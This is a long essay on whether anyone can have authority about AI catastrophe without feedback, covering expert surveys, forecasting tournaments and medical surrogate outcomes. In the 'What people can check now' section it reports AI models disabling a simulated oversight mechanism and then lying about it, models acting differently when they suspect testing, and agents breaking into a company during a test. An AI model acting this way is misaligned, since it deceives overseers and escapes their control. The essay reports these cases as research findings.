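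Their case rests on the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be small enough to be safe. If this argument is right, people get feedback at every stage and can limit the damage.

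They also give examples of failures that people could find and fix. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, partly because the data recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often for sepsis itself. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. After automated trading apparently contributed to a brief stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading. Both failures were serious, but people could still learn from them.

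Narayanan and Kapoor present this picture as the median outcome, without probabilities, so a reader could agree with it and still see a 10% chance of something much worse. Their evidence of slow adoption also supports their economic forecasts better than their view of safety. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) acknowledges that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A misaligned AI wouldn't have to wait either, if one could exist. For misuse, their argument therefore depends on resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and adapt to them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which clarifies the original essay, says institutions should respond nimbly to effects they can't foresee instead of relying on predictions or trying to prevent all harm. This is reasonable if every harm leaves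 institutions able to respond, which is the point in dispute.

Events over the next few years may not settle the disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, set out what they agree on with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon escapes human control. Both sides expect AI to work mostly as a normal tool until someone builds a system that can do nearly everything a person can. If it does so until then, few people should change their minds, because both sides roughly predicted it.

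### What people can check now

Nobody has feedback on whether AI will end in catastrophe, but researchers already have some on several related claims. For example, they can measure what AI systems can do. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They judged, from evidence up to December 2025, that current systems still lacked the abilities a loss of control would require.

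Researchers can also study how present systems misbehave. In one experiment, some AI models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues describe such behaviour as rudimentary, and say the models usually failed in basic ways or were easy to catch. Their assessment predates the incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

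Researchers get feedback on safety methods too, but it can mislead them. In another experiment, people rated an AI's answers, and the AI learned from the ratings. It got better at convincing people that its answers were right, but the answers were no more accurate. Researchers who looked only at the ratings would have seen steady success, like the physician who spread typhoid while diagnosing it. In a third experiment, an AI learned to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. This result supports both sides of the argument, because what the AI learned in training failed under new conditions, but researchers discovered the failure with almost no harm.

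A more worrying finding is that AI models increasingly respond differently when something suggests they are being tested. If a system behaves well only when tested, researchers are learning in what Hogarth called a wicked environment, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is still too little evidence to say whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control.

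Critics quoted in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* complain that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could falsify. It is fair to ask for one where their claims can be tested. One reader of Barak's post, who shares many of Yudkowsky and Soares's fears, would be less worried if current models had close to zero failures on safety tests, or if researchers completely understood how GPT-2 Small works, a tiny model by today's standards. But the reader adds that neither result would probably change their overall view. Another reader warns that aiming for zero measured failures will make any fall in the failure rate look like progress.

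Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the danger is small. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so people who look back will always find that it hasn't happened, whether they were safe or lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence, since a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen has good grounds to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have noticed being dead. The disagreement hardly matters for AI, because nobody has yet built a system that could kill everyone, and we would be here today whether or not such a system would do it.

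### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how to respond to AI before the evidence is complete, because its abilities change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues, whose work drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may introduce useless or harmful measures that could be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

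The dilemma resembles the choice over leaded petrol, but with petrol a late answer still protected the next generation. A simple model shows what difference this makes. Let p be the probability that a catastrophe is coming unless somebody prevents it, H the harm it would do, and C the cost of acting early. Let w be the probability that early measures work, and q the probability that a clear warning arrives in time. Assume that people who get such a warning can still prevent the catastrophe, also at cost C. Acting early is then better when:

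p × w × [(1 − q) × H + q × C] > C

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 5%, H is 1,000 and C is 10. The table gives the net benefit of acting early.

| Chance of a warning in time | Early measures always work | Early measures work 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5 | −8 |
| 50% | +15 | −2 |
| 10% | +35 | +4 |

Everyone in this example agrees that the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, but they can still disagree about what to do. Someone who shares Barak's confidence in early warnings will want to wait, while someone who shares Yudkowsky's doubts about them will want to act unless the available measures are very poor.

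The size of the harm matters just as much. Bostrom notes that the harm of an existential disaster is much greater if we count the welfare of future generations. If H were 100,000, acting early would be better in every cell of the table. But the same arithmetic would justify expensive precautions against many dangers that people can only imagine, and it assumes that a failed measure costs no more than C.

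Kapoor and Narayanan dispute that assumption. They think a restriction needs stronger justification when it is based on anticipated harms, falls on people who aren't responsible for the harm, or requires governments to bypass their normal procedures. They also doubt that governments could stop dangerous AI from spreading, because the core techniques are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. In their original essay, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

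Raising the chance of a timely warning would help under either view. In the example, raising it from 50% to 90% cuts the expected loss of waiting from about 25 to about 5. That could justify funding incident reporting and independent testing, even for someone who opposes restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal. But better monitoring gives a warning only if dangerous systems show signs of danger before they can do irreversible harm, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will.

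## Does missing feedback weaken experts and dissenters equally?

Nobody has ever found out whether a forecast of AI catastrophe was right. Someone who disagrees with the experts about AI could turn this into an argument for ignoring them:

1. Authority on a question requires feedback on that question.
2. Nobody has had feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. So nobody has authority on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
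4. So a dissenter has no reason to give the experts' opinion more weight than their own.

If the argument is correct, missing feedback weakens experts and dissenters equally. An engineer with thirty years in the field and a taxi driver who has read two articles would both be guessing.

An expert can have authority on a question without getting feedback on that question. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone alive today will be there to check it. But an astronomer who makes that prediction has authority, because the same method has correctly predicted many earlier eclipses.

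So the argument needs a weaker claim, that authority requires feedback on the question or on others like it. It then has to show that nobody has had feedback on anything sufficiently like an AI catastrophe, which is harder. Earlier eclipses are relevant to one in 2130 because they involve the same sun and moon. Barak and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether a dangerous AI would resemble today's systems. People who work with present systems are learning much more about dangerous ones if Barak is right than if Yudkowsky is.

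### What the experts have left

Three groups have some claim to be experts on AI catastrophe, and each of them gets feedback on something nearby.

| Group | What they get feedback on | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, who design and train AI systems | Whether a new method improves a system's results | How much more capable systems would behave, and how governments would respond |
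| Safety researchers, who study how AI systems go wrong | Whether a technique finds or prevents a fault in a present system | Whether it would work on a system able to defeat it |
| Superforecasters, who have top records in tournaments of short-range forecasting | Whether events, mostly political and economic, happened as often as they predicted | Events that are decades away or have no precedent |

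Skill from these nearby questions may carry over. A superforecaster has learned not to say 90% when 60% would be right, and that habit should help on most subjects. But skill can also be limited to questions that provide feedback, as with the financial analysts Kahneman and Klein describe, who could judge a firm but not whether its shares were underpriced.

Even if none of this skill carried over, experts should still have an edge over the dissenter, though a smaller one, because they usually keep other advantages, such as knowing more about the subject. Lewis asks critics of experts how they themselves are better, and that question applies to the dissenter here too.

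The usual answer is that the experts' remaining advantages may not bear on the question. Lewis himself gives an example. Before anyone had been to space, astronomers seemed the obvious people to ask whether spaceflight was possible, and someone who deferred to them might have concluded that it wasn't. Astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed about how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they disagreed about whether anyone could produce it, and astronomers had no expertise in that.

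A researcher who knows exactly how companies train language models may be in the astronomers' position. Her knowledge helps her judge whether developers could find and remove a harmful goal in a model. It helps her much less in judging whether a company would delay a profitable product, or whether people could shut down a system that had copied itself onto computers in fifty countries.

Lewis suggests that people in this situation use their own judgment to work out how the parts of a question fit together, and defer to the relevant experts on each part. For example, a layperson might decide that a catastrophe will happen only if companies build a system capable of causing one, its goals conflict with ours, and nobody stops it in time. She could then ask machine-learning researchers about the first condition, safety researchers about the second, and people who study governments and security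 about the third.

This still leaves a lot to the layperson's judgment. If she gives each of the three things a 70% chance, given the ones before, the chance of a catastrophe is about 34%. If she splits the same story into six steps and gives each one 70%, it is about 12%. Neither she nor anyone else has feedback on which way of dividing the question is better.

### Weakening both sides

Suppose the lack of feedback makes everyone's opinion on a question less reliable. A calculation with invented numbers shows what a dissenter should then believe.

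She starts with a credence of 50% in some claim, or odds of 1 to 1. The experts deny it, and they are nine times as likely to deny it if it is false as if it is true. Her own impression is that the claim is true, and she is three times as likely to have that impression if it is true as if it is false. Then:

odds = 1 × 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or a credence of 25%

Now suppose that neither she nor the experts have had any feedback on questions of this kind, so both opinions are worth less. The experts' denial now counts for only 2 to 1, and her own impression for 1.5 to 1:

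odds = 1 × 1/2 × 1.5 = 3/4, or a credence of 43%

Her credence has risen because the experts' opinion had more evidential weight to lose than her own. But it has moved back towards the 50% she started with, not towards the 75% that her own impression alone would justify. If both opinions were worthless, her credence would be exactly 50%.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the experts' evidence was stronger than hers to begin with, and both are weakened by the same proportion (on a logarithmic scale, because likelihood ratios multiply), the experts' evidence stays stronger until both reach zero. Her credence passes 50% only if she discounts their evidence more than her own. If she cuts theirs to 2 to 1 and leaves her own impression at 3 to 1, her credence rises to 60%. People in effect do this when they dismiss the experts for lack of feedback but go on trusting themselves.

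A dissenter can be justified in keeping her confidence if the experts depended on feedback more than she did. An expert's hunch is only as reliable as the experience behind it, while anyone with the training can check a calculation line by line, as Cornfield's critics could check his argument about Ronald Fisher's gene. So missing feedback may weaken a sound calculation much less than it weakens expert intuition. If the experts' intuitions were worthless and her calculation still supported odds of 3 to 1, she would be right to stay at 75%. But most arguments about AI catastrophe, on both sides, contain several steps that nobody can calculate.

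When all the opinions are weak, the answer depends heavily on where she started.

| Credence before hearing any opinion | With her own impression only | With both opinions at full strength | With both weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 43% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

People who agree that nobody has much evidence about AI can still disagree by a factor of fifty about the risk of extinction. One person notes that humanity has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which suggests that the risk in any one century is normally below 0.1%. Another thinks it is better to compare AI to the arrival of a more capable species, and notes that many species of large animals died out soon after humans reached their continent. Nobody has a record of choosing well between comparisons like these.

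### When opinions are not independent

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if we assume that the dissenter's opinion and the experts' are independent once we know whether the claim is true, so that learning what she thinks tells us nothing more about what they think. This assumption fails if her impression comes from an argument the experts have already considered and rejected. Their 9 to 1 then already reflects that argument, and if she has nothing to add, her credence should be 10%, not 25%.

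The same problem affects agreement among the experts. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A hundred followers add no evidence to the guru's opinion, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. This holds even if agreement isn't guaranteed. If a second expert has an 80% chance of agreeing with the first, whether the first is right or wrong, the second expert's agreement still adds no evidence.

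In the example above, two experts whose denials each count for 3 to 1 would together count for 9 to 1 if they were independent. If the second merely repeats the first, together they count for only 3 to 1, which cancels the dissenter's own impression and leaves her at 50%. The second expert's opinion is worth more if he ran a separate experiment, or if he looked for flaws in the first expert's reasoning and would probably have found any.

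A lack of feedback makes it harder to know whether experts are independent. Astronomers who all learned from the same teacher would still discover his mistakes when a predicted eclipse didn't happen. People who study AI catastrophe have fewer ways of finding out that a shared assumption is wrong. This applies to engineers who have absorbed their company's optimism, to safety researchers who entered the field after reading the same few books, and to the dissenter, who may think she reached her view on her own when she picked it up from a website.

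### Finding out who has authority

Feedback teaches experts, and it lets other people see who the experts are. Goldman is mainly interested in the second use. He asks how a layperson can choose between two specialists who contradict each other, and he thinks the best evidence is often their past record, because some claims that only an expert can judge today will be obvious to everyone later. An ordinary person could not predict the 2130 eclipse in Santa Fe but could see it happen. Someone who has watched several such predictions come true can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the forecaster has special knowledge.

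He adds that people don't need to check every expert in this way. If a few have proved themselves, they can train others and vouch for them. But laypeople often can't check anyone. A juror who hears two expert witnesses can't look up how often each has been right.

A layperson could see a prediction of AI catastrophe come true only when it was too late to matter. She could check that a researcher knows how to build AI systems, and the researcher could vouch for colleagues, but this would show only that they are good at building them. Goldman also lists four weaker kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualifications they have, and whether they have a stake in the answer.

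A layperson can learn something from a debate she can't fully follow. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no reply, the first probably knows more. But a quick, smooth answer may only show that the speaker is practised. Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the dispute over AI, engineers may own shares in their companies, and safety organisations raise money from donors worried about catastrophe. These interests are reasons to discount both sides, but they don't show which side is right.

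*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves, but doubts that they can reliably move from uncertainty to a better justified view by assessing the experts either.

In ethics, even a late check seems to be missing. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, discusses a puzzle for people who think moral questions have objectively correct answers. If some moral truths are hard to see, we would expect some people to be better at seeing them, and deferring to those people would make sense. But we find it odd when a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat believes it is immoral only because his wife says so, though we wouldn't find it odd if he turned left on her advice because she has a better sense of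 direction.

McGrath explains part of the difference in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast on medical ethics. We can tell whether a weather app is reliable by going outside, and whether a cobbler is good by wearing the shoes. But if Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard, two philosophers with very different theories, disagree about what is right, we can choose between them only by using our own moral judgment. Her interviewers point out that someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good guide, but someone with terrible moral judgment will probably choose an expert who shares it.

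Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a factual question, so it has an independent check, but that check may come too late to use. Until then, a layperson is in much the same position as someone choosing between Singer and Korsgaard. To decide whether Yudkowsky or Barak is the better guide to AI, she needs a view on the same question she wanted their help with, which is how AI systems change as they become more capable.

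McGrath doesn't conclude that there are no moral experts. She thinks moral questions differ from others only in degree, because we do get some indirect feedback on them. Unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence that the society is unjust. She also suggests that if you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and you have usually ended up agreeing with the friend after more thought, the friend is probably more likely to be right about your current disagreement. A layperson could judge writers on AI the same way, though this would partly measure which of them is more persuasive.

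The lack of feedback on AI catastrophe supports only the conclusion that nobody can easily prove they have authority on it, not that nobody has it. That is a serious problem for the experts, but it doesn't help dissenters, who can't prove their authority either. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, challenges McGrath partly because her arguments imply that, since many people reject his moral views, he has no good grounds for treating his own moral judgment as especially credible.

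Even if there were no experts, a dissenter would still have reason to doubt her own judgment. Lewis once estimated how much good a doctor does in a career, a question hardly anyone else had studied. He became less confident in his answer after asking himself whether a large group of people at least as reasonable as he was would agree with it.

### What the experts think

Anyone who says that "the experts" are or aren't worried about AI has to decide which experts they mean. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A separate group, asked about the same outcomes happening because people couldn't control AI, gave a median of 10%. The two medians can't both be right,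 because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

The wording affected their forecasts of progress even more. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about machines fully replacing workers in every occupation. These people know a great deal about AI, but their answers to such questions seem to be first impressions, and small changes in the question can shift them by decades.

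Other surveys suggest that the researchers differ in what they have read as well as in what they conclude. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The least worried people were also the least familiar with ideas like this one. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to look them up.

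Safety researchers know the arguments best, and they are more worried. In 2021 Rob Bensinger got answers from 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that AI systems would make the future drastically worse than it could have been by not doing what their operators intended. This covers more than extinction, so we can't compare it directly with the 5%.

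Lewis describes a similar problem in philosophy. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the arguments about God, believe in him. That might be because the arguments are good, or because people who already believe in God are more likely to choose that subject. Lewis gives their agreement less weight because of the second possibility. Safety researchers mostly chose their work because they were worried, so their agreement should also get less weight. The relative calm of other AI researchers should too, since people who thought their work might kill everybody would be less likely to choose it.

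All three surveys took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and opinions may have changed since then.

### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether experts and superforecasters could reach agreement by arguing. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 people took part, and the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

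The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with a team from their own group, then with a mixed team of experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people who could predict what the other participants would say.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The totals for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for AI alone come from the institute's full report.

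| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the risk in question |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, but that the two groups did not come to agree in most risk categories.

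Perhaps the participants didn't argue well enough. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Another wished they could have discussed disagreements on calls instead of in comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and its members often see AI as a major threat.

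The Institute therefore ran a smaller study with more intensive discussion. It recruited 22 people, some who put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and others who put it at about 0.1%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director says that they spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but that their estimates hardly moved.

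The two groups agreed more than these estimates suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would either cause extinction or at least halve the population and greatly reduce human wellbeing, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Much of the dispute was therefore about when such a disaster might happen, and the sceptics thought there was much more time to prevent it.

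Karger thinks the groups also have different general views of the world, such as how fragile society is and how well regulators respond to danger. The tournament gives some support to this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Differences in technical knowledge of AI would not obviously explain that pattern. But the fragility of society affects all of these risks, so a general view about it could still be a good reason to worry about AI.

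An outsider can't settle this just by averaging the two estimates, because the result depends on how she averages them. The ordinary average of 25% and 0.1% is about 13%, but averaging the log odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives about 1.8%. She also has no obvious reason to favour one group. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within two years, and neither group was clearly more accurate overall on the tournament's short-range questions whose outcomes are now known.

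People's estimates of very small risks may also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said the size of this effect surprised the staff, but thought superforecasters and experts would be less susceptible to it.

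Lewis accepts that modesty may be of little help when experts are very divided and outsiders can't tell who has better access to the truth. He advises against expecting to do better alone, since everyone who has tried so far has probably gone wrong somewhere.

### Confident reassurance

The lack of feedback counts against people who are sure AI is safe as much as against people who are sure it is deadly. Yudkowsky has put the chance of catastrophe above 95%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has put it below 0.01%. Suppose each had started from the 5% the median AI researcher gave in 2023. Yudkowsky would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361 in favour of catastrophe to reach 95%, and LeCun would need a ratio of more than 500 against it to reach 0.01%. Either might have arguments that strong, but neither has a record of similar forecasts that would let others check.

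Some people have a low estimate because they started with one, not because they are confident in their own judgment. The philosopher David Thorstad says in *David Thorstad*, another of Pierson and Gibert's interviews, that he doesn't think existential risk is very high. He admires the effective altruism movement's work on poverty and disease because good evidence supports it, and he thinks its more speculative claims about the distant future lack such evidence. If he is right about the evidence, people should stay close to their starting estimate, which supports a low estimate for those who started low. Someone who started at 10% would need a further reason to go lower, and Thorstad has written separately against some of the arguments for alarm.

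If nobody can know what will happen with AI, the politicians and company executives who sometimes dismiss warnings about it for that reason can't know that it is safe. A minister who would spend money to guard against a 5% risk needs a reason to think the risk is much lower before deciding to do nothing, and the experts' lack of feedback isn't one.

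## When an early prediction can stand in for a late outcome

People who disagree about an event decades away sometimes also disagree about what will happen next year. If so, they can check next year's outcome and treat it as evidence about the distant event. An intermediate prediction is a forecast made for this purpose.

Imagine two engineers, Anna and Ben, who disagree about whether a new dam will last a hundred years. Anna thinks the builders used the wrong kind of stone, which will react with the cement and slowly break up the concrete. Ben thinks the concrete is sound. Neither will live to see who is right, but they can inspect the dam in five years. The inspection will help to settle their argument under three conditions:

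1. Anna and Ben give different probabilities to what the inspection will find.
2. They write those probabilities down beforehand.
3. What the inspection finds has a real bearing on how long the dam will last.

### Different probabilities, written down first

Suppose Anna sees an 80% chance of deep cracks within five years and Ben sees a 20% chance. Deep cracks would favour Anna by a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and an inspection that found none would favour Ben by the same ratio. An onlooker who started out 50% confident in each should become 80% confident in whichever of them did better. But if Anna had predicted only fine surface cracks, which nearly all concrete develops, Ben would have agreed with her, so the onlooker should have stayed at 50% when her prediction came true.

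A list of someone's successful predictions is therefore weak evidence until we know what the other side expected. A prediction can also be much stronger evidence when it fails than when it succeeds. If Anna is 99% sure there are deep cracks and Ben is 50% sure, finding them only about doubles the odds that Anna's view is right, while finding none divides those odds by 50.

The cracks would be the same evidence whether or not anybody had predicted them, but writing the probabilities down beforehand matters because people who already know a result find it hard to say how likely they would have thought it. If the inspection finds cracks, Ben can say every large dam cracks a little. If it finds none, Anna can say the reaction must be slower in cold water. Either excuse might be true, but if they can always find one, no inspection will change their minds.

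*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over whether anyone can forecast world politics decades ahead. One camp thinks it is hopeless, and the other thinks it is possible on some topics. The researchers imagine two sets of results, one in which experts beat everybody else on every topic and one in which they never do. The sceptics could call the experts' successes a lucky streak, and the optimists could blame the failures on badly chosen topics or untrained forecasters. Neither camp has said how much a given result would change its mind. Tetlock and colleagues want opponents to negotiate this before the results arrive, and to keep a public score of who honours the agreement.

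Vague wording also lets people reinterpret a result. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1977 forecast that the average fuel efficiency of American cars would be 27 to 29 miles per gallon. New cars used less fuel than the older ones still on the road, so the forecast could be right about one group and wrong about the other. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for instance if a government stops publishing the figures.

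Anna and Ben could meet the first two conditions and still learn nothing about the next hundred years. For example, the cracks might have come from one hard frost and go no deeper than a hand's width. Medical researchers have studied this kind of mistake more carefully than anyone else.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use in place of the late outcome they care about. A trial that counts heart attacks may need thousands of patients and many years, while a trial that measures blood pressure can finish in months.

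Researchers used to think that an early measure was good enough if it was closely correlated with the late outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice asked for much more. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measure deserves the name "surrogate" only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the late outcome. Later writers usually break his definition into four parts, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* does:

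1. The treatment changes the late outcome.
2. The treatment changes the early measure.
3. The early measure predicts the late outcome.
4. Among patients with the same early measure, knowing who had the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome.

The last requirement is by far the hardest to meet, because the treatment's whole effect has to pass through the early measure. If a drug lowers blood pressure but also damages the kidneys, a patient on the drug will do worse than an untreated patient with the same blood pressure, so blood pressure is no longer a surrogate for the late outcome.

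A measure can therefore be a good surrogate for one treatment and useless for another. Prentice gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. Researchers can reasonably compare two anti-smoking courses by counting how many people quit, but they couldn't use that count to judge a pill that is supposed to stop cancer from forming.

His discussion of breast cancer screening shows how hard it can be to define a suitable measure. Deaths take many years to count, so researchers wanted to count diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it hardly ever die of the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it have the same chance of dying whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but tends to make the second harder to meet.

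Prentice was somewhat pessimistic about his own idea. He pointed to a large American trial in which men who received help with smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol improved on these measures but didn't show the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

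### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and killed the patient

After a heart attack, many people have extra, early heartbeats. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. They also had drugs that suppressed the beats, and many prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this worked. Its researchers first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and checked the patient's heartbeat with a portable recorder. They kept only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, about 75% of the first 2,309 recruits. Then they randomly assigned these patients to keep taking the drug that had worked or a placebo. In 1989 they stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying.

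| After about ten months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Journal Watch (1991) calls the difference in total deaths highly significant. The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeat, which doctors were trying to prevent.

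The extra beats did predict death. But they may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them would not repair the damage. The drugs also harmed patients in some way that the recorder didn't show and the researchers could not explain at the time. Patients with the same calm recording had different chances of surviving, depending on whether a drug had produced the calm.

A cardiologist could hardly have noticed this alone. Among 20 such patients on the drugs, she would expect between one and two deaths in ten months, compared with fewer than one if they were untreated. Meanwhile, the treatment would appear to be working in every recording. Her feedback was fast, cheap, clear and repeatable, but it didn't show whether the drugs were keeping her patients alive.

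### Combining several early measures

A treatment that bypasses one early measure may still show up in another. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang used this idea in 2019 to build what they call a surrogate index. To estimate how a training course will affect people's employment over nine years, a researcher would do the following:

1. Find older records that follow people for nine years, and work out how well their jobs in the first year and a half, taken together, predict their employment over the whole period.
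2. Use that formula to predict nine-year employment for everyone in a new experiment, from their first year and a half.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who took the course with the average for people who didn't.

The four economists tried this on a California experiment whose nine-year results were already available. An index built from the first six quarters came close to the nine-year effect.

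The method needs three assumptions. First, the two groups in the experiment must not differ systematically except in whether they take the course, which random assignment ensures. Second, the course must affect later employment only through the early measures in the index, which is Prentice's last requirement applied to the index as a whole. Third, the early measures must predict later employment in the same way in the new group as in the old records. A recession that made early jobs less secure would break the third assumption, no matter how many early measures the researcher combined.

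All of these checks depend on past cases in which somebody recorded both the early measure and the late outcome. For an event that has never happened, such as human extinction, the link between them has to rest on an argument about causes. Prentice thought researchers would usually need such an argument anyway, since data alone rarely show that a treatment affects the outcome only through the early measure.

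### Ehrlich, Simon and the price of five metals

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, argued that a growing population would use up the planet's resources and bring disaster. Julian Simon, an economist, thought people would find new supplies and substitutes faster than resources ran out. They couldn't wait a century to find out, so in 1980 they bet on the price of metals.

Simon let Ehrlich choose the metals and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. According to Our World in Data, they put $200 on each metal and adjusted the prices for inflation. If the combined price of the five metals rose, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would.

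In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for about $576. *Luck or insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) puts the fall in the real price of the five metals at 36%. The two figures agree if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars, because the original $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,580 after inflation, and $576 is 36% of that.

The bet between Simon and Ehrlich was excellent as a prediction because both men committed in advance to precise terms and expected different results. But it was only weakly linked to the question they were arguing about. As Kirchner observes in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, the wager wasn't really about metal prices.

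Prices depend on much more than scarcity. *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) lists changes in demand, the business cycle, political upheaval, cartels and speculation among the other causes. In 1985, for example, the price of tin collapsed when a group of governments that had been holding it up ran out of money, which had little to do with how much tin was left in the ground.

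Kiel and colleagues then calculated who would have won if the two men had made the same bet in other years. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 possible ten-year bets between 1900 and 2008, with an average return of 12.8%. He would have won 59.5% of the 84 possible 25-year bets. The decade they chose was among the 15 worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

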